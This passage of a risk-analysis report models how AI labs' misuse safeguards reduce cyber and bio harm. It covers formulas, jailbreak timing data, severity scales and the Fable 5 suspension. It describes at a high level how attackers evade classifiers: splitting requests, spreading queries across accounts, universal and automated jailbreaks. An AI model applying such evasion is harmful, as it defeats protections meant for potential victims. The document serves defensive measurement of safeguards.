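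Bans are harder to place because they work in several ways. The threat of a ban may deter people, a ban itself cuts off an attacker's access, and the need for a new account delays their return. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* described deterrence as generally relevant only to insiders such as employees, but the 2025 standard does not include this restriction. A lab's users are outsiders, but like employees, they have accounts that can be monitored and closed.

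The definition of the loss event determines whether a ban is prevention or response. If the loss event is a jailbreak, banning the user afterward is a response. If the loss event is an attack on a hospital, banning someone who is still planning the attack is prevention, because nobody has suffered a loss yet. An analyst who follows FAIR-CAM's diagram and enters all detection and response under loss magnitude would miss the ban's effect on how often attacks succeed.

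Safeguards also affect one another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can get past classifiers by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking parts, or by spreading their questions over several accounts. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, so they probably strengthen the classifiers as well as reducing contact. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise proposes combining refusals, access restrictions and better defences for society to make misuse "difficult or unappealing".

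### The two-stage formula

Since blocked attackers can still attack, the chance of success has to be an average over those who get the model's help and those who don't:

loss events a year = N × [g × p_AI + (1 − g) × p₀]

Here N is the number of attacks attempted on victims each year, g is the share of attackers who get past the lab's safeguards and obtain useful help, p_AI is the chance of success with that help, and p₀ is the chance without it. In FAIR's terms, N is threat event frequency and the expression in square brackets is vulnerability. With 200 attempts, a 3% chance of success with help and a 0.5% chance without, the results are:

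| Attackers who get past the safeguards | Calculation | Loss events a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 × 3% | 6 |
| One in ten | 20 × 3% + 180 × 0.5% | 1.5 |
| None | 200 × 0.5% | 1 |

Rearranging the formula separates the harm that the safeguards can affect from the harm they can't:

loss events a year = N × p₀ + g × N × (p_AI − p₀) = 1 + 5g

One loss event a year would happen without the model. The model can add as many as five more, depending on its safeguards. Safeguards that block nine attackers in ten therefore cut the added harm by 90% but the total by only 75%.

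The ransomware gangs in SaferAI's model were already succeeding without AI, so the lab is not an outer wall that every attacker has to get through to reach the victim. A FAIR analyst might still treat it as one, because FAIR-CAM counts each outer layer of a layered defence as avoidance for the layers inside it. The calculation would then be 200 × 10% × 3% = 0.6 loss events a year, fewer than if the AI model did not exist. Treating the lab this way would be reasonable if p₀ were practically zero, as it may be for a novice who could never manage the attack alone.

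In the formula, an attacker either gets past the safeguards or doesn't. Clymer and colleagues instead treat safeguards as a delay. A delay also changes the attacker's chance of success, but calculating that change requires an estimate of how long the attacker will keep trying.

### Getting g right

The analyst must count all attacks on victims, including those by people the lab turned away, because identity checks reduce attackers' contact with the model but not necessarily their contact with victims. Suppose identity checks turn away 100 of the 200 attackers, and classifiers stop 80 of the 100 who get an account. That leaves 20 with the model's help, so g is 10% and the forecast is 1.5 loss events a year. An analyst who starts from the lab's account records sees only 100 attackers and forecasts one loss event a year. The missing 0.5 events come from the 100 people who were turned away and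 attacked anyway.

Using average chances of success can also make the forecast too low if the people who get past the safeguards are unusually skilled. Suppose 20 of the 200 attackers are experts who succeed 12% of the time with the model and 2.75% without it. The other 180 succeed 2% of the time with it and 0.25% without it. The averages over all 200 are still 3% and 0.5%. If the experts are the 20 who get past the safeguards, there will be 2.85 loss events a year, almost twice the forecast of 1.5. The safeguards will have blocked 90% of attackers but prevented only 63% of the loss events the model would otherwise have added.

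If the model instead helps novices much more than experts, the safeguards that let only experts through will prevent more than 90% of the added harm. Across the nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more, so the analyst has to estimate this for each scenario.

AI may also increase the number of attempts, as well as their success rate. If the model's reputation persuaded another 100 people to attack, they would add three loss events a year without safeguards, for a total of nine. With safeguards that let through one in ten attackers, the total would be 1.8 if the blocked newcomers gave up and 2.25 if they carried on unaided. If they carried on, even a model that refused every attacker would leave 1.5 loss events a year, compared with one if the model had never existed.

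Finally, g changes over time. FAIR-CAM has a separate category, variance management, for activities such as auditing and patching that keep other defences working. The FAIR Institute gives a formula for a defence that is either fully working or useless:

reliability = (1 − failures per year / 365)^(days each failure lasts)

Reliability here is the chance that no failure began recently enough to still be in effect. Suppose a lab's safeguards stop everyone except when a universal jailbreak is in circulation, and a new one appears 12 times a year. If each takes ten days to repair, reliability is about 72%, g is 28% and the forecast is 2.4 loss events a year. If each takes one day, g falls to about 3% and the forecast to 1.2. Monitoring and repair therefore reduce the frequency of harm even though they don't block individual requests. The calculation assumes that attackers are no more likely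 to try while a jailbreak is public, so it probably understates g.

### One multiplier for each kind of release

An analyst can avoid estimating these steps separately by giving each way of releasing a model a single number. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, took this route. They wanted a common measure for comparing labs' capability thresholds, and chose expected harm. For each type of attack *j*, they multiply attempts a year (N), the probability of success (P) and the harm per success (h), much as the SaferAI researchers do. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI and without it, summed over all types of attack:

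added harm = Σ (N_AI,j × P_AI,j × h_AI,j − N_0,j × P_0,j × h_0,j)

They then adjust for how the lab releases the model:

added harm under release condition r = s_r × added harm under public access

The exposure multiplier s is 1 for public access through an API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. It can exceed 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

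In the example with 200 attackers, public access without safeguards adds five loss events a year. A multiplier of 0.1 reduces that to 0.5, and adding the one event a year that would happen anyway gives 1.5, the same as the two-stage formula. If only the experts get through, the right multiplier is 0.37, the share of the added harm that remains. The multiplier equals g only when the people who get past the safeguards gain as much from the model as everyone else would.

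Anterola and colleagues allow for such differences in their appendix by giving separate multipliers for five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled fraudsters (tier 1) to nation states (tier 5). The last column applies the multipliers to their estimate of the harm added by Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Release condition | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Added harm a year |
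|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted users only | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Each multiplier combines five factors:

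s = A × C × T × D + L

Each factor roughly matches one kind of safeguard, except L. Identity checks limit A, attackers' access to the model, and refusals limit C, how much of its capability they can still use. Rate limits reduce T, throughput, and monitoring reduces D, the failure of detection. L is leakage through routes around all of these safeguards, such as stolen weights. For trusted users, A rises from 0.01 in tier 1 to nearly 1 in tier 5, because a nation state can pose as a legitimate customer. If leakage is small, C, T and D must multiply to about 0.1 in both tiers.

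In the table, safety filters remove about 42% of the added harm, while restricting access to trusted users removes more than 99%. These figures are assumptions, though, and it seems odd that filters remove 55% of the harm from nation states but only 40% of the harm from low-skilled fraudsters, who should be worse at finding jailbreaks.

### How the 1.5% target comes about

To find how far exposure must fall, Anterola and colleagues divide a tolerable level of harm by the harm under public access:

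maximum multiplier = $1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015

A lab would therefore have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, or to about 0.7% for a limit of $500 million. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which applies it to damage from a single incident. The added harm estimated here is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds, so the comparison is meant only as an order-of-magnitude one.

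The $67.9 billion rests on a long chain of illustrative inputs, which the authors chose themselves and call priors. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then divide that total among ten types of attack, choosing attempts, success rates and damages that add up to it. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which makes $80 billion. AI adds 20% more attempts, and these succeed 12% of the time:

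0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

This calculation raises the success rate only for new attempts and keeps the original 80 million at 10%, although the general equation also includes AI's effect on existing attempts. If AI raised their success rate to 12% as well, phishing alone would cause another $16 billion of harm. The same change across all six types of attack in the lowest three tiers adds $96.5 billion, which brings the total to about $164 billion and lowers the target from 1.5% to 0.6%.

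Other changes raise the target. Anterola and colleagues count no benefit from defenders' use of AI. They calculate that if this use prevented three quarters of the added harm in the lowest two tiers, the total would fall to about $31 billion, which corresponds to a target of 3.3%. The uncertainty in the $500 billion has an even larger effect, since the target runs from about 0.7% to 7% over that figure's 90% range.

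For some attacks on large companies, they took a 60% success rate from a test in which Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 simulated network intrusions. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, many of them from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, gives only 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the total estimated harm by less than a quarter, because most of it comes from phishing and other common crimes.

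Anterola and colleagues warn against using these inputs for release decisions without independent validation. They also used single values throughout and left the Monte Carlo simulation for later. They are more confident that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm, a finding that holds across the range of cybercrime estimates. Their proposed capability threshold, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated intrusion from start to finish.

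### The data that either method needs

A single multiplier is convenient for choosing between kinds of release, and it can include routes that bypass the safeguards, such as the theft of a model's weights. It is less useful to a lab that wants to know what to fix. A multiplier of 0.1 might mean that identity checks exclude nine attackers in ten, or that everyone gets in and the classifiers stop nine in ten, and these cases need different improvements. An analyst using a single multiplier can also count deterrence twice, by taking the number of attempts from a period when safeguards were already deterring people and then reducing it again for deterrence.

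To replace their assumed multipliers with measured ones, Anterola and colleagues say that independent auditors would need data on:

- how often identity checks accept people they should reject, and how well they detect faked faces or documents
- how often jailbreaks succeed
- how often misuse gets past monitoring
- how often attackers take over legitimate accounts
- how easily attackers can get access indirectly, for example through front companies
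- misuse by the lab's own staff
- how well the lab protects the model's weights from theft

The two-stage formula needs most of the same data to estimate g, plus the chances of success with and without the model. Some of this data may not be public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence of how well safeguards work across AI's varied real-world uses, and wide differences in how much developers disclose about their safeguards and monitoring.

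## Whether the strength of safeguards can be measured

The two-stage formula needs g, the share of attackers who get useful help from a model despite its safeguards. Labs don't publish that number. Analysts can find how long experts took to break a model's safeguards, how serious a particular jailbreak was, or how good a lab's safety policies look on paper, but none of these is a probability. Expert attack time comes closest, because analysts need only a few more facts to convert it into one.

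### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The best-known timings are in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's red teamers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The 40-fold difference mentioned earlier is between a model that took them 10 minutes to jailbreak and a later one that took just over seven hours. Both times are for requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The red teamers broke the first model with a publicly known weakness, but had to develop something new for the second. Once they had a universal jailbreak, the model's answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so most of the protection came from the time it took to find the jailbreak.

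The time it takes to break a model's safeguards depends on the type of misuse. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the institute, said that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. An analyst with a ransomware scenario therefore can't use the biological figure. Times also vary between companies, with recent models ranging from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The analyst can't infer a time from the model's capability either, because in data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

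Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric", and the seven hours seem to come from a single search. If a red teamer has the same chance of success in every hour, search times follow an exponential distribution. One search of seven hours is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from two hours to about 280. If both models had one search each, the true ratio between their average times could be anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. Ten searches per model with the same 40-fold difference in averages would narrow that range to between 16 and 100.

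The real uncertainty is probably smaller than this. Reusing a public weakness is quick every time, so luck had little to do with the ten minutes, and the institute saw progress in other tests too. But a forecast based on the figure of 40 would rely on very little data.

As in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the chance of success depends on attackers' patience. If the two averages really are ten minutes and seven hours, attackers as skilled as the red team would find a jailbreak this often:

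| Attacker gives up after | Average search of 10 minutes | Average search of 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 13% |
| 7 hours | almost 100% | 63% |
| 40 hours | almost 100% | 99.7% |

The stronger safeguards stop most people who have only an hour to get past them, but almost nobody who has a working week. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, but it doesn't say how much longer. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, partly because a novice might be unable to use the answers.

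Expert hours may also be becoming an outdated measure of safeguard strength. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software finds the jailbreaks, an attacker's main cost may be computing rather than skilled labour, and a price in dollars is more informative than a count of hours. FAR.AI already reports dollar prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, where breaking the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, as it did for Grok 4.5.

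When safeguards hold, the tester learns only a lower limit on their strength. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours and each hour had the same small chance of success, finding nothing would rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The rate could still be just below that, in which case a few hundred hobbyists who put in 10,000 hours between them would find about ten. Others could use a jailbreak once any one of the hobbyists posted it online.

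Testers must also agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's definition sets a cut-off of three quarters of requests, whereas Anthropic's requires a prompt to unblock "an entire class of harmful behaviors" and gives no percentage. Two testers could therefore record different results for the same attack.

### Grading a jailbreak that somebody has found

In summer 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with industry partners. Its purpose is to let companies and governments describe the seriousness of a jailbreak in the same terms. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes, and each axis has a rough counterpart in the two-stage formula:

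| Axis | What it grades | Nearest term in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | p_AI − p₀, the rise in their chance of success |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the same technique works on | The number of scenarios it affects |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | g, the share of attackers who get useful help |
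| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | g, and perhaps N, the number of attacks |

Assessors add the four scores and convert the sum into one of five levels: none (level 0), low, medium, high or critical (level 4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 and the scoring stops. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the lab cannot quickly fix the jailbreak, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

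Capability gain depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now be level 0, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. This is the right way to estimate added harm, since it excludes what attackers could do anyway.

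The scale applies only to jailbreaks that somebody has already found. A critical rating tells a lab to act fast, but gives no indication of how soon the next critical jailbreak will turn up. Counting the ratings doesn't help much either, because a lab that pays for reports will collect more jailbreaks than one that never looks. To forecast harm, an analyst would need something like this:

added loss events a year = Σ (jailbreaks a year × days each stays open × added loss events per day)

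with one term in the sum for each severity level. The level is a guide to the last factor alone. Suppose a lab has five medium jailbreaks a year, and each stays open for ten days and adds 0.01 loss events a day. Together they add 0.5 loss events a year. A critical jailbreak that appears once every five years, stays open for two days and adds one loss event a day contributes 0.4. In this example the medium ones do slightly more harm.

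### Adding ranks

The total score doesn't determine how many times as harmful one jailbreak is as another, because the scores don't establish how much a point on each axis changes expected harm. For example, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three axes has a total of 7, as does one that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. If a point of capability gain multiplies expected harm by ten and a point on any other axis doubles it, the first jailbreak is 125 times as harmful as the second. If the multipliers are swapped, the second is 125 times as harmful as the first.

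Adding the scores would be valid if every point on every axis multiplied the harm by the same amount, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests it intends something like this. Somebody would still have to check the multipliers against data on real attacks. The rule about zero capability gain already works like multiplication, since a zero on that axis cancels the other scores. Discoverability has no such rule, although a technique that only a trusted researcher knows does no harm until somebody else finds it.

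The one-way adjustment makes sense for an emergency team, which would rather overreact than miss something, but it can bias a forecast. If assessors are as likely to start too high as too low, and correct only the ratings that are too low, the average rating will be too high.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) rate the strength of each security control from 0 to 3 and work out how feasible each kind of attack remains, also from 0 to 3. They state explicitly that these scores are not probabilities or frequencies. Their framework covers the security of AI software projects, such as whether a project scans its code for known flaws, and not a lab's defences against misuse.

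When Huang and colleagues set some of one project's controls to the maximum, its summary index fell from 324 to 266. The index combines ranks, so this 18% drop is not an 18% reduction in risk. The worst attack remained as feasible as before because the controls that would stop it were still missing. Huang and colleagues also proved that strengthening a control in their framework never makes an attack more feasible. Users can therefore trust the direction of a change in the ratings, but its size doesn't measure the change in the chance of an attack.

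### What a 34% rating is a percentage of

Ratings of labs are even further from measuring a success rate. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion was scored on a seven-step scale from 0 to 100%, depending on how fully the policy addressed it. The criteria fall into four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54%.

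Anthropic's 34% is the average of its marks under the four headings (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%), none of which involved testing its safeguards against attacks. Safeguards against misuse come under risk treatment, along with measures such as protecting the model from theft. For these too, the researchers checked whether a policy commits the company to a practice, not whether the practice works. A lab that stopped every attack would therefore score 0% if it published no policy, while one that ignored its own flawless policy could score 100%. The researchers acknowledge this gap, noting that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its policy had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

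The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The indicators include benchmark results and protections against users retraining a model to remove its safeguards, but also whistleblowing policies and military contracts. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. Anthropic's score is about twice Meta's 1.32, but only because of the convention for converting letters to numbers. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores are "not certifications" of how safely individual models perform in use.

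The ratings might still predict security, if labs that write good policies also tend to build good safeguards. Four of the companies have also been through FAR.AI's tests:

| Company | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute | Cost of a universal jailbreak (FAR.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
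| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | Under $300 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | $58 |

The two companies with the best ratings are the two whose models held up, which is mildly encouraging, though it would happen by chance one time in six. The two sets of ratings are also not independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for one of the six areas. They also disagree in places. For example, SaferAI rated Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while the institute's experts rated it well below.

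Even if SaferAI's ratings rank the companies correctly, they don't show how much stronger one company's safeguards are than another's. Anthropic's score is about twice xAI's, but a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's model probably costs more than 240 times as much as one for xAI's. To turn a rating into a probability, somebody would have to plot ratings against attack results for many companies and check whether the points follow a curve. Four companies are too few, and the policies SaferAI rated are older than the models FAR.AI attacked.

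### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The controls lasted until 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

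According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

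The government's reasoning is harder to reconstruct. The Future of Life Institute, which is independent of both sides, reports that the Commerce Department cited national security. It also describes why officials might have been nervous. An earlier Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. A bypass that gave the public those abilities would have been very serious. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported Anthropic's objection that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. On 26 June, when the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made "significant progress". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security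 Guardrails* in Infosecurity Magazine presented the model's new limits as a response to the government's concerns.

None of the three kinds of score would have settled the dispute. Anthropic had the best ratings from both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, but SaferAI had rated a policy that Anthropic had since replaced, and the Institute stopped collecting evidence six days before Fable 5 came out. Red-teamers had found no *universal* jailbreak in their thousands of hours of testing, and the Amazon report didn't contradict that, since the bypass was narrow. On the severity scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models has no capability gain, so it is level 0. That rating is hardly neutral, though, because Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute began and did the comparison with other models itself.

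Anthropic's comparison is a good way to judge how much harm this particular bypass could do, because if other models give the same help, p_AI is no higher than before. But the bypass was also evidence about the safeguards in general. Outsiders found a harmless gap within three days of release, which raises the question of how likely a harmful one was.

How much the Amazon report should have raised officials' doubts about Fable 5's safeguards depends on how often strong safeguards have harmless gaps. Suppose officials had put the chance that the safeguards were weak at 10%, and thought weak safeguards would show a minor gap within three days 90% of the time. The report should have raised their estimate to only 14% if strong safeguards would show such a gap 60% of the time, but to 50% if strong safeguards would show one 10% of the time.

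Anthropic's account supports the lower figure. The company had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks that got into this margin but no further. This is plausible, but a company could say the same after any bypass. Counts of minor and serious jailbreaks in earlier models, with the hours of searching that produced each count, would have given both sides better evidence.

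A separate dispute was over whether Fable 5 had already suffered a worse failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model shortly after its release. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers came from a different model and the rest contained only public information. Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, so someone who receives a worrying answer may not know which model wrote it. Whether an analyst would have recorded this case as a success depends on whether they counted claimed jailbreaks or only confirmed ones.

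### Over 99% of one technique

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Vulnerability is therefore less than 1% for attackers who use that exact technique once, but other attackers may succeed more often. Suppose a fifth of attackers use the reported technique and the rest use others that work 5% of the time. If the reported technique had always worked before, the new classifier cuts the overall success rate from 24% to about 4%. If that fifth of attackers then switches to the other techniques, the rate is 5%. The classifier helps a great deal in both cases, but nearly all the remaining successes come from techniques that Anthropic didn't measure.

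Anthropic did not say how many trials the figure is based on. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that a block rate is above 99% needs about 300 attempts, all of them blocked. The attempts also have to vary as an attacker's would, because repeating one prompt 300 times would show only that the classifier handles that prompt consistently.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Any classifier can reach a 100% block rate by blocking everything, so a block rate means little without the share of legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic doesn't give that share. It does report that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their opinion is useful, but it doesn't give an analyst a number to use in a FAIR calculation.

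### A measurement that could go into the formula

An estimate of g applies to a particular group of attackers. Whoever runs the test should name that group, such as people who can program but have no security training, state what kind of access it has, and recruit testers who resemble its members. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but might not survive further training by a user. A safeguard that is strong against people who only use a model can therefore be weak against people who can retrain it.

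Everyone in the test should also get the same fixed budget, for example 40 hours and $500 of computing, and the result is the share who succeed within it. Repeating the test with a second budget, perhaps ten times as large, would show whether the safeguards stop attackers or only delay them. The two results would also give two points on the effort curve that Clymer and colleagues need for their risk model.

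Repeating the trials takes the most work. If one of 20 testers succeeds, the best estimate of the success rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If none of the 20 succeeds, the test rules out only a success rate above 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 testers with no successes, or 12,000 hours at 40 hours each. Testers can therefore measure mediocre safeguards with fairly little work, but measuring the strongest ones, which labs most want to measure, takes at least as much work as the whole red-teaming campaign for Fable 5 seems to have taken.

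The trials have to be independent, because 20 testers who share discoveries may amount to a single trial. Real attackers do share discoveries, though. If each of 100 attackers independently has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that at least one finds it is 99.4%, and if that person posts it, g is close to 100% until the lab fixes it. A tester should therefore report both the chance that one person succeeds alone and the chance that anyone in the group does, and the analyst should choose between them based on how much the attackers communicate.

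Finally, a measured g is valid only for a limited time, because attacks and defences both change quickly. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks. Anthropic replaced a classifier within three weeks of Fable 5's release, so a test from launch week described safeguards that no longer existed by July. Any report of g should include the versions of the model and safeguards tested, and the result should expire when either changes, when a new kind of attack appears, or after a few months in any case.

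## Estimating attempts with little or no incident record

A lab cannot forecast harm without N, the number of attacks attempted each year (FAIR's threat event frequency), even if it has measured g perfectly. The experts in SaferAI's ransomware study disagreed about N far more than about the chance of success.

The evidence on N depends on the type of misuse. Criminals now use AI in cyberattacks often enough for governments to report a trend. As of early December 2026, no AI-enabled biological or chemical attack with mass casualties was publicly known. The nearest recent cases are much smaller. KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. Phillips's *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (2026) reports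 a federal indictment for possessing a toxin, on charges unrelated to AI.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers use software designed for security testing that lets an AI agent do much of the work. They combine it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The article gives no count of attacks, though the security company CrowdStrike told a conference it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

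Japan has published numbers. Companies there must report a breach of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's figures for spring and October, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives those for September and the previous fiscal year:

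| Period | Breaches reported | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

At September's rate, companies would have reported about 160 breaches in those 16 days, so the other 670 reports need an explanation. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI. A company that has lost data may never find out what tools the thief used. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead many of its customers to file reports. If the average attack produced four reports, the 830 reports would have come from about 210 attacks. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true number of breaches is higher.

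The incident record can also lag behind events. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Perhaps victims were slow to report, or attackers adopted AI before they began attacking more often. An analyst who relied on the record at the start of November would have left the estimate unchanged.

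Incident records also miss undetected attacks. The NCSC says current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but future ones may not be (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Suppose defenders detect 80% of 1,000 attacks one year. The next year there are 1,500 attacks, but the tools are stealthier and defenders detect only 40%. Recorded attacks would fall from 800 to 600 even though actual attacks rose by 50%.

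Most importantly for FAIR, breach reports don't include failed attempts. A count of 830 breaches implies 8,300 attempts if one in ten succeeds, but 83,000 if one in a hundred does. The reports therefore don't show whether Japan's attackers tried more often in October or succeeded more often.

AI labs can see some failed attempts. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. The organisations that kept the attackers out might never have known that anyone had tried. But labs choose which cases to publish, so counting published cases doesn't give an attempt rate. A 2025 study by Rodriguez and others, which Murray and colleagues cite, drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI. To estimate an attempt rate from those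 incidents, an analyst would need to know what period they cover and what share of all attempts they represent. Labs also can't see what people do with open models on their own computers, and cheap open models are one of the two main sources of AI that the NCSC described.

### Capability and adoption

Attackers may take years to adopt a capability, or never adopt it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that how often attackers will use a model depends only partly on its benchmark scores. It also depends on whether AI lowers their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little expertise and helps them evade defences.

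Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent emails at almost no cost. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, better writing might make a scam less profitable.

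The attacks of autumn 2026 fit their argument fairly well. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI instead gave them speed and persistence at low cost. A benchmark that tests whether a model can find a new kind of flaw would have been a poor guide to those gains.

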